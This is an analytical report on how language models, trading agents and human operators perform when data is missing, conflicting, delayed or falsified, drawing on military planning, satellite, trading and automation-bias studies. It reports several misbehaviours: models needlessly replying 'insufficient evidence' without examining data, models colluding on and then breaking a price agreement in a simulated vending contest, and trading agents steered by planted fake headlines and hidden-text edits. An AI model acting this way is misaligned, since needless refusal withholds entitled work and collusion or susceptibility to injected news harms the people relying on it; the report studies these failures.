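Li and colleagues didn't test human officers on the scenarios, so there is no human score to compare with 0.52 or 0.48. Even an ideal decision-maker would do worse with less information. If the only sentence about a rebel gun position is missing, nobody can plan to attack it, and the plan loses points for a missed target.

The more often a text repeats important facts, the more slowly a perfect planner's score should fall as sentences are removed. Suppose her score is proportional to the important facts that remain. If each fact appears in only one sentence, removing 40 per cent of the sentences lowers her score by 40 per cent. If each fact appears in two sentences, she loses it only when both are removed, which happens 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

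| Sentences removed | Claude's score | Share of its full-text score lost | Perfect planner's loss, facts stated once | Perfect planner's loss, facts stated twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| 40% | 0.74 | 12% | 40% | 16% |
| 60% | 0.52 | 38% | 60% | 36% |

Claude's scores fell about as much as a perfect planner's would if the text stated every fact twice. Li and colleagues read the sudden steepening of the curve as a sign that models cannot cope gracefully with lost information, but repetition in the text would produce the same shape. The match may be a coincidence, since real scenarios state some facts once and others many times, and it doesn't show that Claude made perfect use of the remaining facts. It does mean that the scores alone can't separate the harm that missing facts would do to any planner from the harm the model added. Researchers could separate the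 two by giving the same damaged scenarios to experienced officers, or by marking each plan against the best one the remaining facts allow.

The models make some errors of their own even when the data are adequate. Li and colleagues print a plan that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for the Chad scenario with no information removed. It relied on frightening the rebels with a fake warning of a helicopter attack, although the dust storm had grounded the helicopters and the rebels could see the dust. It also called for snipers to shoot at fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles, some of them next to the hospital.

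Even a perfect planner would struggle with contradictory reports. If two equally credible sources put a gun battery on opposite sides of a river, and she has no other evidence, she can only guess which is right. But she could point out the conflict and make a plan that works in both cases. The models' habit of ignoring one report is therefore better evidence of a fault than the score of 0.48, although there is no count of how often they did this. The scores of 0.74 and 0.48 are also not enough to conclude that a contradiction does more harm than a gap of the same size. Some sentences contain no tactical data, so damaging 40 per cent of the sentences is not equivalent to damaging 40 per cent of the tactical data points.

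### What random damage leaves out

*WARBENCH* removes sentences at random, much as the scattered cloud over the armoured column hid vehicles regardless of their type. An enemy who could hide one fact about the office block would choose the presence of heavy weapons on its upper floors, not the building's age or the temperature. If only one sentence mentions those weapons, randomly removing 20 per cent of the text leaves it in place four times out of five. Claude's small loss at 20 per cent therefore probably understates the danger to an army whose opponent chooses what goes missing.

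The models may also have used memory to fill gaps. Li and colleagues replaced country names with labels such as "Nation A", but all three commercial models still refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict. Li and colleagues attribute the refusals to filters on sensitive subjects, which suggests the models could still identify the conflict. A model that recognises a battle may be able to restore a deleted fact from memory, which it could not do in a new war. Li and colleagues did discard scenarios that models could recite, but their more sensitive statistical check for memorised text worked only on the downloadable models.

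None of the ten points in the tactical score depends on sparing civilians, so a plan that destroyed the hospital could still score well. Li and colleagues measured compliance with the laws of war separately. With the full text, compliance ranged from 92 per cent for Claude down to 31 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, and the small models often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that they were protected. For the damaged scenarios, they report only the tactical score, so it is unknown whether a model attacks a hospital more often when the sentence about the hospital is missing. Similar information was missing at Kunduz, where the list of protected sites wasn't loaded.

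Three of the tested models also served as judges, and a model may favour its own writing. But each judge supplies only a third of the mark, so if Claude marked its own plans 0.06 too high, its score would rise by 0.02. That could change a close ranking, but a constant bias can't explain a fall from 0.84 to 0.48. The lack of a published check on the tactical marks is a bigger weakness. The comparison with human experts covered only whether a plan was legal. On a sample of 27 scenarios, AI judges agreed with the experts 89 per cent of the time on average when using the checklists, and 71 per cent without them.

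Li and colleagues write that they ran every model, including GPT-5.4, in January and February 2026, but *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) dates GPT-5.4 to 5 March. They may have had early access or made a mistake, but the discrepancy is another reason for an independent repeat.

### Deadlines and written reasoning

An army may want a model that runs on a computer in a vehicle, in case the link to a data centre fails. Li and colleagues therefore timed the three small models on a gaming laptop against a five-second limit. The models took 27 to 31 seconds on average to write a plan, and almost none finished in time. Storing each model's internal numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 cut the averages to 17 to 20 seconds, but fewer than 15 per cent of the plans met the limit. This compression also made the plans worse. Phi-3 Mini's score fell from 0.22 to 0.12,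 and Llama-3.2-3B's legal compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent.

This test measures speed and provides little evidence of how a deadline affects decisions. Li and colleagues let every model finish before applying the limit, and the scenario didn't change while the model was writing. They report no times for the six large models. The five-second limit is also very short for a full battle plan. The officer in the port example had about 30 seconds per candidate, and almost all the reported average times would fit within that.

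Five of the nine models could write out their reasoning before answering. Doing so raised the tactical score by only 0.02 on average and legal compliance by 3.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues found that models which reasoned in writing were more likely to mention legal limits before deciding. They call written reasoning a highly effective safeguard. The gain is too small to support that description, although the method is easy to adopt. They also measured the gain only on undamaged scenarios, and research on unanswerable questions gives reason to doubt that it carries over to missing data.

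### Declining to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that had no good answer. Some lacked a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. Others rested on a false premise, depended on personal opinion or concerned events after the model's training. The right response was to abstain, by declining to answer, asking for more information or making uncertainty clear. Some of the questions were ordinary mathematics and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. These altered problems have a clearer standard for a correct response than *WARBENCH*, because an ideal respondent would get full marks by pointing out what was missing.

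Abstention, or declining to answer, ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on one set of medical questions. Larger versions of the same model were hardly any better. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average than the ordinary models they came from. When a reasoning model was allowed to reason at greater length, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The model often expressed doubt or invented the missing fact in its written reasoning, then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models had some internal grasp of whether a problem could be solved but failed to abstain.

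Another language model classified which answers counted as abstention, and its labels matched human labels 88 per cent of the time. That seems good enough to detect large differences. The bigger problem is that the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones behave differently.

In *EarthRecord*, Zhang and colleagues gave twelve AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and open files, up to four decades of raw satellite data for each of 56 places. The agents answered 238 questions about changes such as lost forest or shrinking lakes, and could always reply "insufficient evidence". That was the correct reply to twelve questions, because too few clear images existed. Each agent attempted every question three times, so it had 36 attempts at these twelve. GPT-6 Astra gave the correct reply in all 36 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 5.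 Twelve questions is a small sample, but the results show that the best agents can recognise when they have too little evidence, at least when they have the option of reporting it.

Some models now decline to answer too often. On 41 answerable questions that required an agent to map something from the images, such as a burned area, GPT-6 Astra and two other OpenAI models replied "insufficient evidence" in 46 to 67 per cent of attempts, usually without having looked at any images. When they did answer, they were right at least 85 per cent of the time. In a competitive setting, declining needlessly does the same harm as any other delay.

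The form of the question also has a large effect on how often models give false answers. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the correct answers from reading-comprehension questions and found that models gave a false one 17 to 100 per cent of the time. Adding an explicit "none" option lowered the rate for every model, to between 10 and 56 per cent, though ten of the eleven models also rejected more questions that did have an answer. Two Gemini models had almost identical accuracy but differed by 42 percentage points in how often they gave false answers, so a buyer can't use accuracy scores to judge which model will decline to answer when it should. A targeting or trading system that must return a ranking gives its model no "none" option, and *WARBENCH* tested its models under much the same constraint.

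### Facts that arrive one at a time

In a real operation, facts may arrive late rather than never. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 tasks that models usually handle well, such as writing short programs, querying databases and solving school mathematics, and split each into several messages. A problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs became five messages, and only the last said that some snowballs melt. A simulated user, played by a small language model, sent at most one new fact at a time. The fifteen tested models were not told that more facts were coming.

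By the end, a model could have received every fact, so a perfect assistant would have lost no performance. The tested models lost 39 per cent of their average performance compared with when they got the whole instruction at once. (Other parts of the paper give 35 per cent or 25 points, but 39 per cent matches its table of results.) When Laban and Hayashi put the same split-up facts into a single message, performance stayed at 95 per cent of the original, so the rewording did not cause that loss.

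The models did worse mainly because they became less consistent. A model's good runs were only 16 per cent worse, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. Models tended to guess at details they hadn't received, offer a full solution too early, and keep building on it after new facts had shown it to be wrong.

Another experiment isolates the effect of those early attempts. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59 when the facts arrived one at a time, 77 when the user then repeated them all in a final message, and 91 when it received those facts in a fresh conversation. The last two cases differ only in the preceding conversation, so the model's own earlier text lowered its score by 14 points. The study didn't test military tasks, but a planning assistant that has already drafted a strike on a "fuel store" might make the same kind of mistake when a later message says the building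 has a new tenant.

These models are now old, and training can reduce the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) raised a small Llama model's score from 45 to 72 per cent on instructions given piecemeal. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested newer models in dialogues where later requests depend on earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 per cent on opening requests and 68.6 per cent on the second follow-up. That is a much smaller loss, but the tests aren't equivalent, because each *ToolTurns* request is a new subtask and its scoring leaves out some of the earlier evidence. How much a model from late 2026 would lose on the original test is still unknown.

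### Conflicting evidence

Companies often connect a language model to a search tool that finds relevant documents for it to read. *Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of that time were "highly brittle" when the documents disagreed. Later tests separated different reasons for disagreement. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) combined ambiguous questions, which have more than one right answer, with up to two documents containing false information and others that were irrelevant. The reason for a disagreement also matters in war, where two reports that place a gun battery on different sides of a river may both be true if the battery moved between reports. A system that always discards one will miss the move.

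Outside military tests too, models often seem to report one side of a contradiction without mentioning the other. *ConflictScore* (2026) gave three leading models contradictory passages on 100 subjects and asked for a short report on each. They often committed to one position, and instructions to give a balanced account helped only a little. The paper calls these results suggestive. *KC-Bench* (2026) tested nine models as agents that had to notice a conflict and then take a safe action. Results varied so much by subject that an average would mean little. A preview version of Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 80 per cent of personal-assistant tasks but only 7 per cent of those in a category called "Region".

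*EarthRecord* has the most informative test of how recent models handle contradictory data. In 22 cases, Zhang and colleagues altered one satellite's data while the ground stayed the same. In most of these cases, they scaled the satellite's readings from 2018 onwards by up to 20 per cent. The other satellites' data remained accurate, and comparing satellites would have revealed every alteration, so an ideal analyst would have done as well as with unaltered data.

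The agents lost 53.5 per cent of the answers they had previously got right in all three attempts. When Zhang and colleagues instead removed 5 per cent of the clear images at random, as a control, only 12 per cent of such answers changed. Among the best models, Claude Opus 5.5 lost 7 of 21 correct answers and GPT-6 Astra lost 11 of 21. In one case an agent wrote that a second satellite showed no significant decline in vegetation, but still reported a decline. The agents mentioned a break in the data in 21 per cent of the failed attempts, but blamed the instrument in only 3.5 per cent. In the other attempts where they mentioned a break, they attributed it to drought, land clearing or some other change on the ground, or left the cause open.

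This test is also closer to deception than the random damage in *WARBENCH*, because Zhang and colleagues kept only alterations big enough to change the conclusion of a standard method. It is limited as evidence about war because no opponent adapted to the agents, and nobody warned the agents that the data might be false, as a competent intelligence staff would.

Agents can also make the opposite error and rely on prior knowledge over the data they are given. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested AI agents on 18 questions about gene activity in cells. The agents received each question with the original data, with the relevant evidence deleted, and with the evidence edited to support a different answer. Claude agents were right 95 per cent of the time with the original data and 83 per cent of the time with no data at all, so most of their correct answers didn't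 require the data. Only 41 per cent of their answers were both correct and responsive to the deletion and the edits. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene in question was missing from the file and named it anyway as "the only option left". On ten of the questions, hiding the genes' names raised the share of runs that followed the edited evidence from 58 to 93 per cent, which suggests that remembered facts about the genes had sometimes overridden the data.

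The satellite agents trusted new data that were false, while the biology agents often ignored new data they were supposed to follow. Making a model more willing to believe new evidence would reduce the second error but increase the first. A staff that receives a report contradicting an old label faces the same choice, since the report may be a correction or a deception. To tell which, a model needs an independent source to check the report against. The satellite agents had one but mostly failed to use it.

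## Controlled tests: AI in games, trading and simulated business

AI systems can play games extremely well even when many facts are hidden from them. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus, a program that plays two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker, at Carnegie Mellon University. Each player holds two cards that the other can't see, and bluffing is a large part of the game. In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt the same hands twice with the sides reversed. Libratus finished about $1.8 million ahead in chips.

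Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. The same year, DeepMind's AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players in StarCraft II, a war game in which players command armies in real time and see only the ground near their own forces. AI can therefore win despite hidden information, deceptive opponents and time pressure.

### What the games supplied

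The poker programs learned by playing against themselves. After a practice hand, the program estimated how much better each alternative action would have done. It added these differences, called regrets, to a running total for each action and then chose the actions with the highest totals more often. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, this process approaches a strategy of mixed bets and bluffs that cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. The method has no such guarantee in six-player poker, but it still worked well enough for Pluribus to win.

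The way AI handles hidden information in games depends on conditions that a battlefield doesn't provide. A poker player who holds two cards knows that her opponent has one of 1,225 other pairs, so a program can list them all and give each a probability. The planners in the port example had no list of everything a warehouse might have become. Observations in poker are also reliable, because face-up cards are always what they appear to be. StarCraft allows some decoys, but its rules fix what they can look like and how long they last.

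The rules of a game also stay the same from practice to match, and a program can play a huge number of practice games. DeepMind gave each AlphaStar agent up to 200 years' worth of games. An army cannot fight the same war repeatedly to learn which reports to trust, and a trading program that practises on old prices is learning about a market that has since changed.

### Live markets and simulated shops

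Researchers have recently tested language models in less tidy competitions. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* examines whether a model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. In the first season of Nof1's Alpha Arena contest, six models started with $10,000 each and traded cryptocurrencies. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The other four lost between 42 and 59 per cent, although Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts the largest loss at 63 per cent.

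With only one account per model over two weeks, we can't tell skill from a lucky guess about which way prices would move. Protos notes that three of the four losers bet on falling prices more than the other models did. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that in a later season a new version of Grok gained 12 per cent on average and made money in all four contests. That is somewhat better evidence of skill, but that season also lasted only about two weeks.

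*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a simple baseline of buying equal amounts of the same 20 large American stocks and holding them. The baseline returned 0.4 per cent. Eight of the 13 models did better, returning 1.1 to 2.5 per cent, although the paper's abstract describes most models as struggling to beat the baseline. Repeat runs of some models gave returns too similar for randomness in the models' answers to explain the difference from the baseline. GLM-4.5, for example, returned 2.3 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. But all these runs covered the same four months and ignored trading costs. When Chen and colleagues changed the dates, every model trailed the baseline in a falling market and beat it in a rising one.

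*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models on live prices and news over 50 days and also found that a high rating for general ability did not imply good trading. Live testing keeps future information out of the data, but another model can't be tested live on the same 50 days. *When Agents Trade* (2025), another live test, found that the software framework around a model affected results more than the choice of model did. Differences between models' results can therefore come partly from their frameworks.

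In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, models run simulated vending-machine businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a single-player version with hostile suppliers and delays, scored as the average of five runs. Vending-Bench Arena adds rivals who can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in the latest round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. A broken promise is a false input that ordinary data checks would miss. Measuring how much it cost would require comparing the final balances with those from a run in which the rivals kept their word.

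Wang (2026) made the largest attempt to rule out luck in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replaying three periods of the US stock market in 91 runs. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a run's random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

| Test | What the models saw | Length | Models | Repeats |
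|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | Live cryptocurrency market | Just over two weeks | 6 | One account each |
| StockBench | Prices, company figures, recent news | 82 trading days | 13 | Three runs each |
| LiveTradeBench | Live prices and news for stocks and prediction markets | 50 days | 21 | Live days can't be repeated |
| Vending-Bench Arena, latest round | A simulated business and rivals' emails | One simulated year | 3 | Balances averaged over runs |
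| Wang's benchmark | Prices, technical indicators, timed headlines | Three periods of 217 to 253 trading days | 6 | 91 runs in all |

No model in Wang's test had an average return above 8.1 per cent in the 2026 period, when a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 12.1 per cent and a mechanical trend-following rule returned 19.0 per cent. In 2022 all six models lost less than the index, mainly because they held a lot of cash. Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same industry on the same day. The models' choices ranked at the 54th percentile of these alternatives on average, where 50 would mean no skill.

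### Removing the news

These contests show how models perform with messy data, but not how much of a loss the data caused. Few published experiments change a trading agent's data while holding everything else fixed.

The most careful test is in another part of Wang's study. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash each traded all three periods three times, with company names hidden, for a total of 18 runs. Wang then repeated every run with one change to the news.

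| Change to the news | Average change in return, percentage points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| No headlines | −0.3 | −3.4 to +2.7 |
| Another company's headlines | −2.2 | −5.3 to +1.1 |
| Headlines from the evening after the decision included | −1.4 | −4.4 to +1.9 |

All three intervals include zero, so even putting news under the wrong company did no measurable harm to returns. In the unaltered runs, the models gave news as the reason for 29 per cent of their decisions and tended to buy companies with favourable headlines, but those headlines had almost no relation to how a stock performed over the next five days. The models gained nothing from accurate news, so they had nothing to lose when it was deleted, and the result does not show that they handle bad data well. The intervals are also wide enough to include a loss of five points from the misplaced headlines. Missing news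 did worsen one of seven measures of risk, since the agents' largest five-day loss was 0.8 points bigger without headlines.

Chen and colleagues concluded from a smaller test that news and company figures are both important. The model Kimi-K2's return fell from 1.9 to 1.4 per cent when they removed the news, and to 0.6 per cent when they also removed the company figures. But its returns on the same 20 stocks had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across identical runs, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. GPT-OSS-120B's return did not fall when they removed the news and fell by 2.2 points when they removed both, but its standard deviation was 3.9 points.

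Accurate news may be of little use if it arrives late. *Track or Follow?* (2026) found that 72 per cent of online news items about company earnings appeared after the company's own filing. A language model's judgments of the news had a rank correlation of 0.119 with the market's reaction to the event, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation fell to 0.023 when the reaction was measured from the first trade after the article appeared, when a reader could act on it.

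Very few experiments, if any, have delayed a trading agent's news feed by a minute, an hour and a day to measure how quickly news loses its value. The closest evidence is about how slowly the agents themselves make decisions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed 15 academic trading systems and found that the most widely used took more than four minutes per decision. The price may have moved by the time such an agent places its order, which could plausibly cause losses, but the length of the delay doesn't show how much money is lost.

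### Falsifying news, prices and holdings

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave trading agents fake news while leaving prices unchanged. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks over a replay of one October. An agent that chose its own tools and steps returned less with fake news (5.3 per cent) than with no news (7.8 per cent) or real news (11.6 per cent). But each figure covers a single month, and the tables don't show how much returns varied between repeated runs.

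A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, returned 5.8 per cent when fed fake news. Yan and colleagues call this close to its normal result, but their other tables list its undisturbed return as 0.9 or 1.0 per cent. If those are the right comparison, the agent did better with fake news, which suggests that other differences between the runs affected the results.

In another experiment the researchers also falsified the prices. The feed showed Microsoft down 61 per cent and Apple down 60 per cent in a day, and the agent spent 78 per cent of its cash on the two apparent bargains. The next day the feed showed a complete recovery, and the agent sold everything. These trades were reasonable if the prices were true, so at that stage the data were at fault, although a careful trader would have checked such large falls against a second source. On the third day the agent made a separate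 error in tracking its own trades, believing it still owned the Apple shares it had sold.

The most damaging false data concerned the agents' own holdings. Yan and colleagues told the fixed-sequence agent at every step that it still owned shares it had already sold. It kept selling and built up a large bet against a rising market, and its account fell from $5,000 to $1,929. They told the other agent that it owned none of a stock it actually held, so it kept buying more. The false record made this agent invest recklessly, but its return rose from 7.8 to 9.8 per cent because the stock went up, so anyone who looked only at the profit would have thought it had improved.

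Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, avoided this problem by counting changed decisions. They gave an agent built on the small model GPT-4o-mini the same market data for 15 American stocks, with and without an added false item. False information changed 62 per cent of decisions on average. Chance can't explain the effect, because none of the agent's 150 decisions changed when they reran it with no false item. A false report of about 30 words that the chief executive had been arrested changed the decision for all 15 stocks every time.

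The form of the report mattered as well as the claim. In a small test on one stock, removing either the source or the urgent wording from the arrest story cut its success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Adding as many as 240 ordinary headlines made no difference, but none of them contradicted the false one. A test with a genuine denial from the same company would be more informative.

Some of these changed decisions would be sensible for any trader. If a report says investigators have arrested a chief executive, and nothing in the feed contradicts it, selling may be reasonable. The score therefore includes more than the model's own mistakes, a problem it shares with *WARBENCH*. The agent could not look the story up elsewhere, so the test doesn't show whether it would have checked.

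Better models resisted false information only some of the time. When Wang and Saxena gave GPT-5 five of their strongest false items, it changed its decision in 45 per cent of cases. In a different set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored false items that carried a warning label but changed its decision 46 per cent of the time when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. Both models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

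A single false story had little effect on profit. On a $10,000 account, one favourable story left the agent $30 better off on average, and one unfavourable story left it $125 better off. Feeding it favourable stories throughout a two-month replay raised its average result by $1,309, mostly because one stock did very well, while unfavourable ones lowered it by $309. An attacker could reliably influence what the agent bought and sold without reliably making it lose money. Profit over a few weeks is therefore a poor measure of how far false data has distorted an agent's decisions.

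Older trading programs have a similar weakness. In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020), Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues fooled three trading algorithms by making small changes to their market data stream. Wang and Saxena also describe work by Rizvani and colleagues, who altered one day's headlines with look-alike characters and hidden text. The trading system they tested combined price forecasts with a language model's analysis of the news. In the worst case among nine language models, the altered headlines cut annual returns by 17.7 percentage points.

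### When the test contains the answer

A model tested on an old market may have been trained on text about what happened next. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. Its ranking of the moves had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual ranking. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

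In trading tests, what a model learned in training can hide the effect of missing data, as it may have done with *WARBENCH*'s past battles. If a researcher deletes a company's profit warning from a 2022 news feed, the model may still sell the stock because its training data included the fall in price.

Researchers disagree about how much of the reported trading profit comes from memory. According to *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), much of the models' apparent advantage disappeared in an earlier test, FINSABER, which controlled for knowledge of the future and for the selection of only companies that survived. *DatedGPT* (2026) found a smaller effect when it compared models trained only on text from before each test year with versions trained on later text. The later text raised one model's average portfolio return from 0.283% to 0.330%, so most of the return remained without it. In *Detecting Lookahead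 Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), the part of a model's predictive power associated with memory vanished when the test covered a period after its training data ended. *Profit Mirage* (2025) offers tests for measuring how much information about the future leaks into such results.

The news feed can also give a simulated trader future information if researchers match headlines to prices by date alone. A headline from 16:05 is then paired with that day's 16:00 closing price, so the trader buys at a price set before the news came out. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good company news and bet against the stock after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule gained 0.32 per cent per trade. With the correct times and purchases at the next day's opening price, it lost 0.07 per cent. The headlines and prices were accurate in both versions, but the first had discarded the time of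 publication, much as the port database lost the age of its "fuel store" label.

Hiding names and dates only partly prevents models from drawing on outcomes in their training data. Chen and colleagues instead tested their models on months after the training data ended. Wang's news-removal test relied mostly on hidden names, since two of its three periods, 2020 and 2022, fall within both models' training data. Of its 18 runs, only Gemini's three in the 2026 period fell entirely after the model's training data ended. That is too few to show how missing news affects a model whose training data doesn't include the outcome.

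## Experiments on people using AI advice under time pressure

In the trading tests, a model's decision became an order without anyone's approval. Most military AI systems instead advise a person, who may notice that the advice is wrong and reject it. Experiments can measure how often people reject wrong advice.

### Accepting wrong advice

The US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that controllers could redirect in flight, and it expected to launch as many as 128 in one strike. In an early military experiment, described in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should recommend which missile to send to a newly discovered target. They gave 64 engineering students about 90 minutes of training, then two problems to solve from a printed table of missiles and targets. The table showed how many minutes remained to redirect each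 missile, and fellow students timed the answers with stopwatches. In one problem, the table also had symbols ranking the missiles that the software suggested. For half the students, these suggestions were wrong because the software could not use a piece of intelligence that the students had.

The students decided faster with a recommendation, whether or not it was right. They gave more wrong answers when the recommendation conflicted with the intelligence, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But problems with conflicting intelligence may be harder, and Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test doesn't establish the cause. They describe another experiment, by Sarter and Schroeder, that made a better comparison. Pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft did worse with wrong advice than with no advice, and best with correct advice.

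*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five untimed practice rounds, they did ten rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

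Participants changed their answers after 23 per cent of recommendations, but this isn't an error rate because it includes changes after correct advice. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by deferring to an adviser, so much of this switching may have been reasonable.

A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured separately how often people accepted wrong advice. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were at most 25 years old and had attended university. It measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to find the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the comparison group switched to it an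 estimated 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent. The paper also gives rates of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent, which are lower because they are shares of all the AI advice, right and wrong.

Even the higher rates understate how persuasive the advice was, because they include people whose first answer was wrong and who had nothing to change when the AI agreed with them. During practice, the public had been right 52 per cent of the time and the cadets 77 per cent. If both groups were as accurate in the timed rounds as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 35 per cent of the public's correct answers and 11 per cent of the cadets'.

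People can also reject good information, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes misread their data and shot down an airliner in 1988. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials with AI advice. The AI's advice was correct in only about half of all trials with advice, so this would mean people rejected roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. However, the study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so the figure probably includes many who had been right from the start and is weak evidence that people distrust AI.

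### Adding a deadline

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues started from the common hypothesis that people under time pressure rely more on automation to cope with the workload. The aircraft experiments can't test this well because the harder rounds both gave people less time and hid more of the aircraft.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) varied only the time pressure on participants in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants played doctors treating aliens. The screen listed an alien's symptoms and the rules for choosing its medicine. The best medicine scored 1 point, a second-best one scored half a point and a wrong one scored nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Participants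 under time pressure saw a 60-second countdown that turned red at zero, but they could still answer after that.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each, either with the countdown or without it.

| | Average score, no clock | Average score, clock | Seconds per puzzle, no clock | Seconds per puzzle, clock | Agreed with wrong or second-best advice, no clock | Agreed with wrong or second-best advice, clock |
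|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

When the advice was shown first, time pressure made people much more likely to agree with a poor recommendation. It also increased the AI's benefit over working alone from 0.11 to 0.23 points per puzzle, because people without help did much worse when they hurried. Some of the extra agreement was probably sensible, since participants could quickly confirm that a second-best medicine worked and accept it for half a point.

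The scoring also rewarded haste. At these average speeds, a person who saw the advice first would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes with the clock and 12 without it. If each point lost to a mistake had also carried a penalty of more than about 2.4 points, the slower pace would have earned more points.

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute periods with and without time pressure. Agreement with poor advice rose from 51 to 56 per cent under time pressure, which could be chance. But people who had worked under time pressure stayed fast after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If soldiers behave the same way, drills that reward speed could make them check advice less even when they have time.

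A deadline can make people rely less on AI advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw the advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less, perhaps because they kept their first answer. The effect of a deadline therefore depends on whether people see the advice before or after they decide.

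### Failing to notice what is missing

Accepting wrong advice is called an error of commission. In the port example, this would mean approving the food warehouse as a target. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no warning, such as overlooking a real fuel store that the software had left off the list.

The main experiments provide little evidence about omissions. Kahn and colleagues state that they could not measure them because participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice. In the alien puzzles, every relevant rule and symptom was on the screen. The Tomahawk experiment comes closest to testing omissions, since the software had not taken into account a relevant piece of intelligence. But the students had been told about it, whereas the aircraft at Kunduz did not have the list that would have identified the hospital.

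A better test would give people surveillance pictures and a software-generated list of the targets in them, with one enemy launcher missing from the list. A second group would search the same pictures without a list. If the second group found the launcher more often, the list would have made people less likely to look for themselves. The test could also use a list of protected sites with a clinic missing. Without such a test, an 8 per cent rate of accepting wrong advice can't be treated as the whole risk of human error.

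### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with military staff in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The first round was a two-week event in Las Vegas in April 2025. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* reports that participants were challenged to develop working software.

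In the next round, DASH 2, the tools matched weapons to targets that others had already identified. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software's accuracy was "on par" with people's. But Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who took part in the series, was more cautious. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

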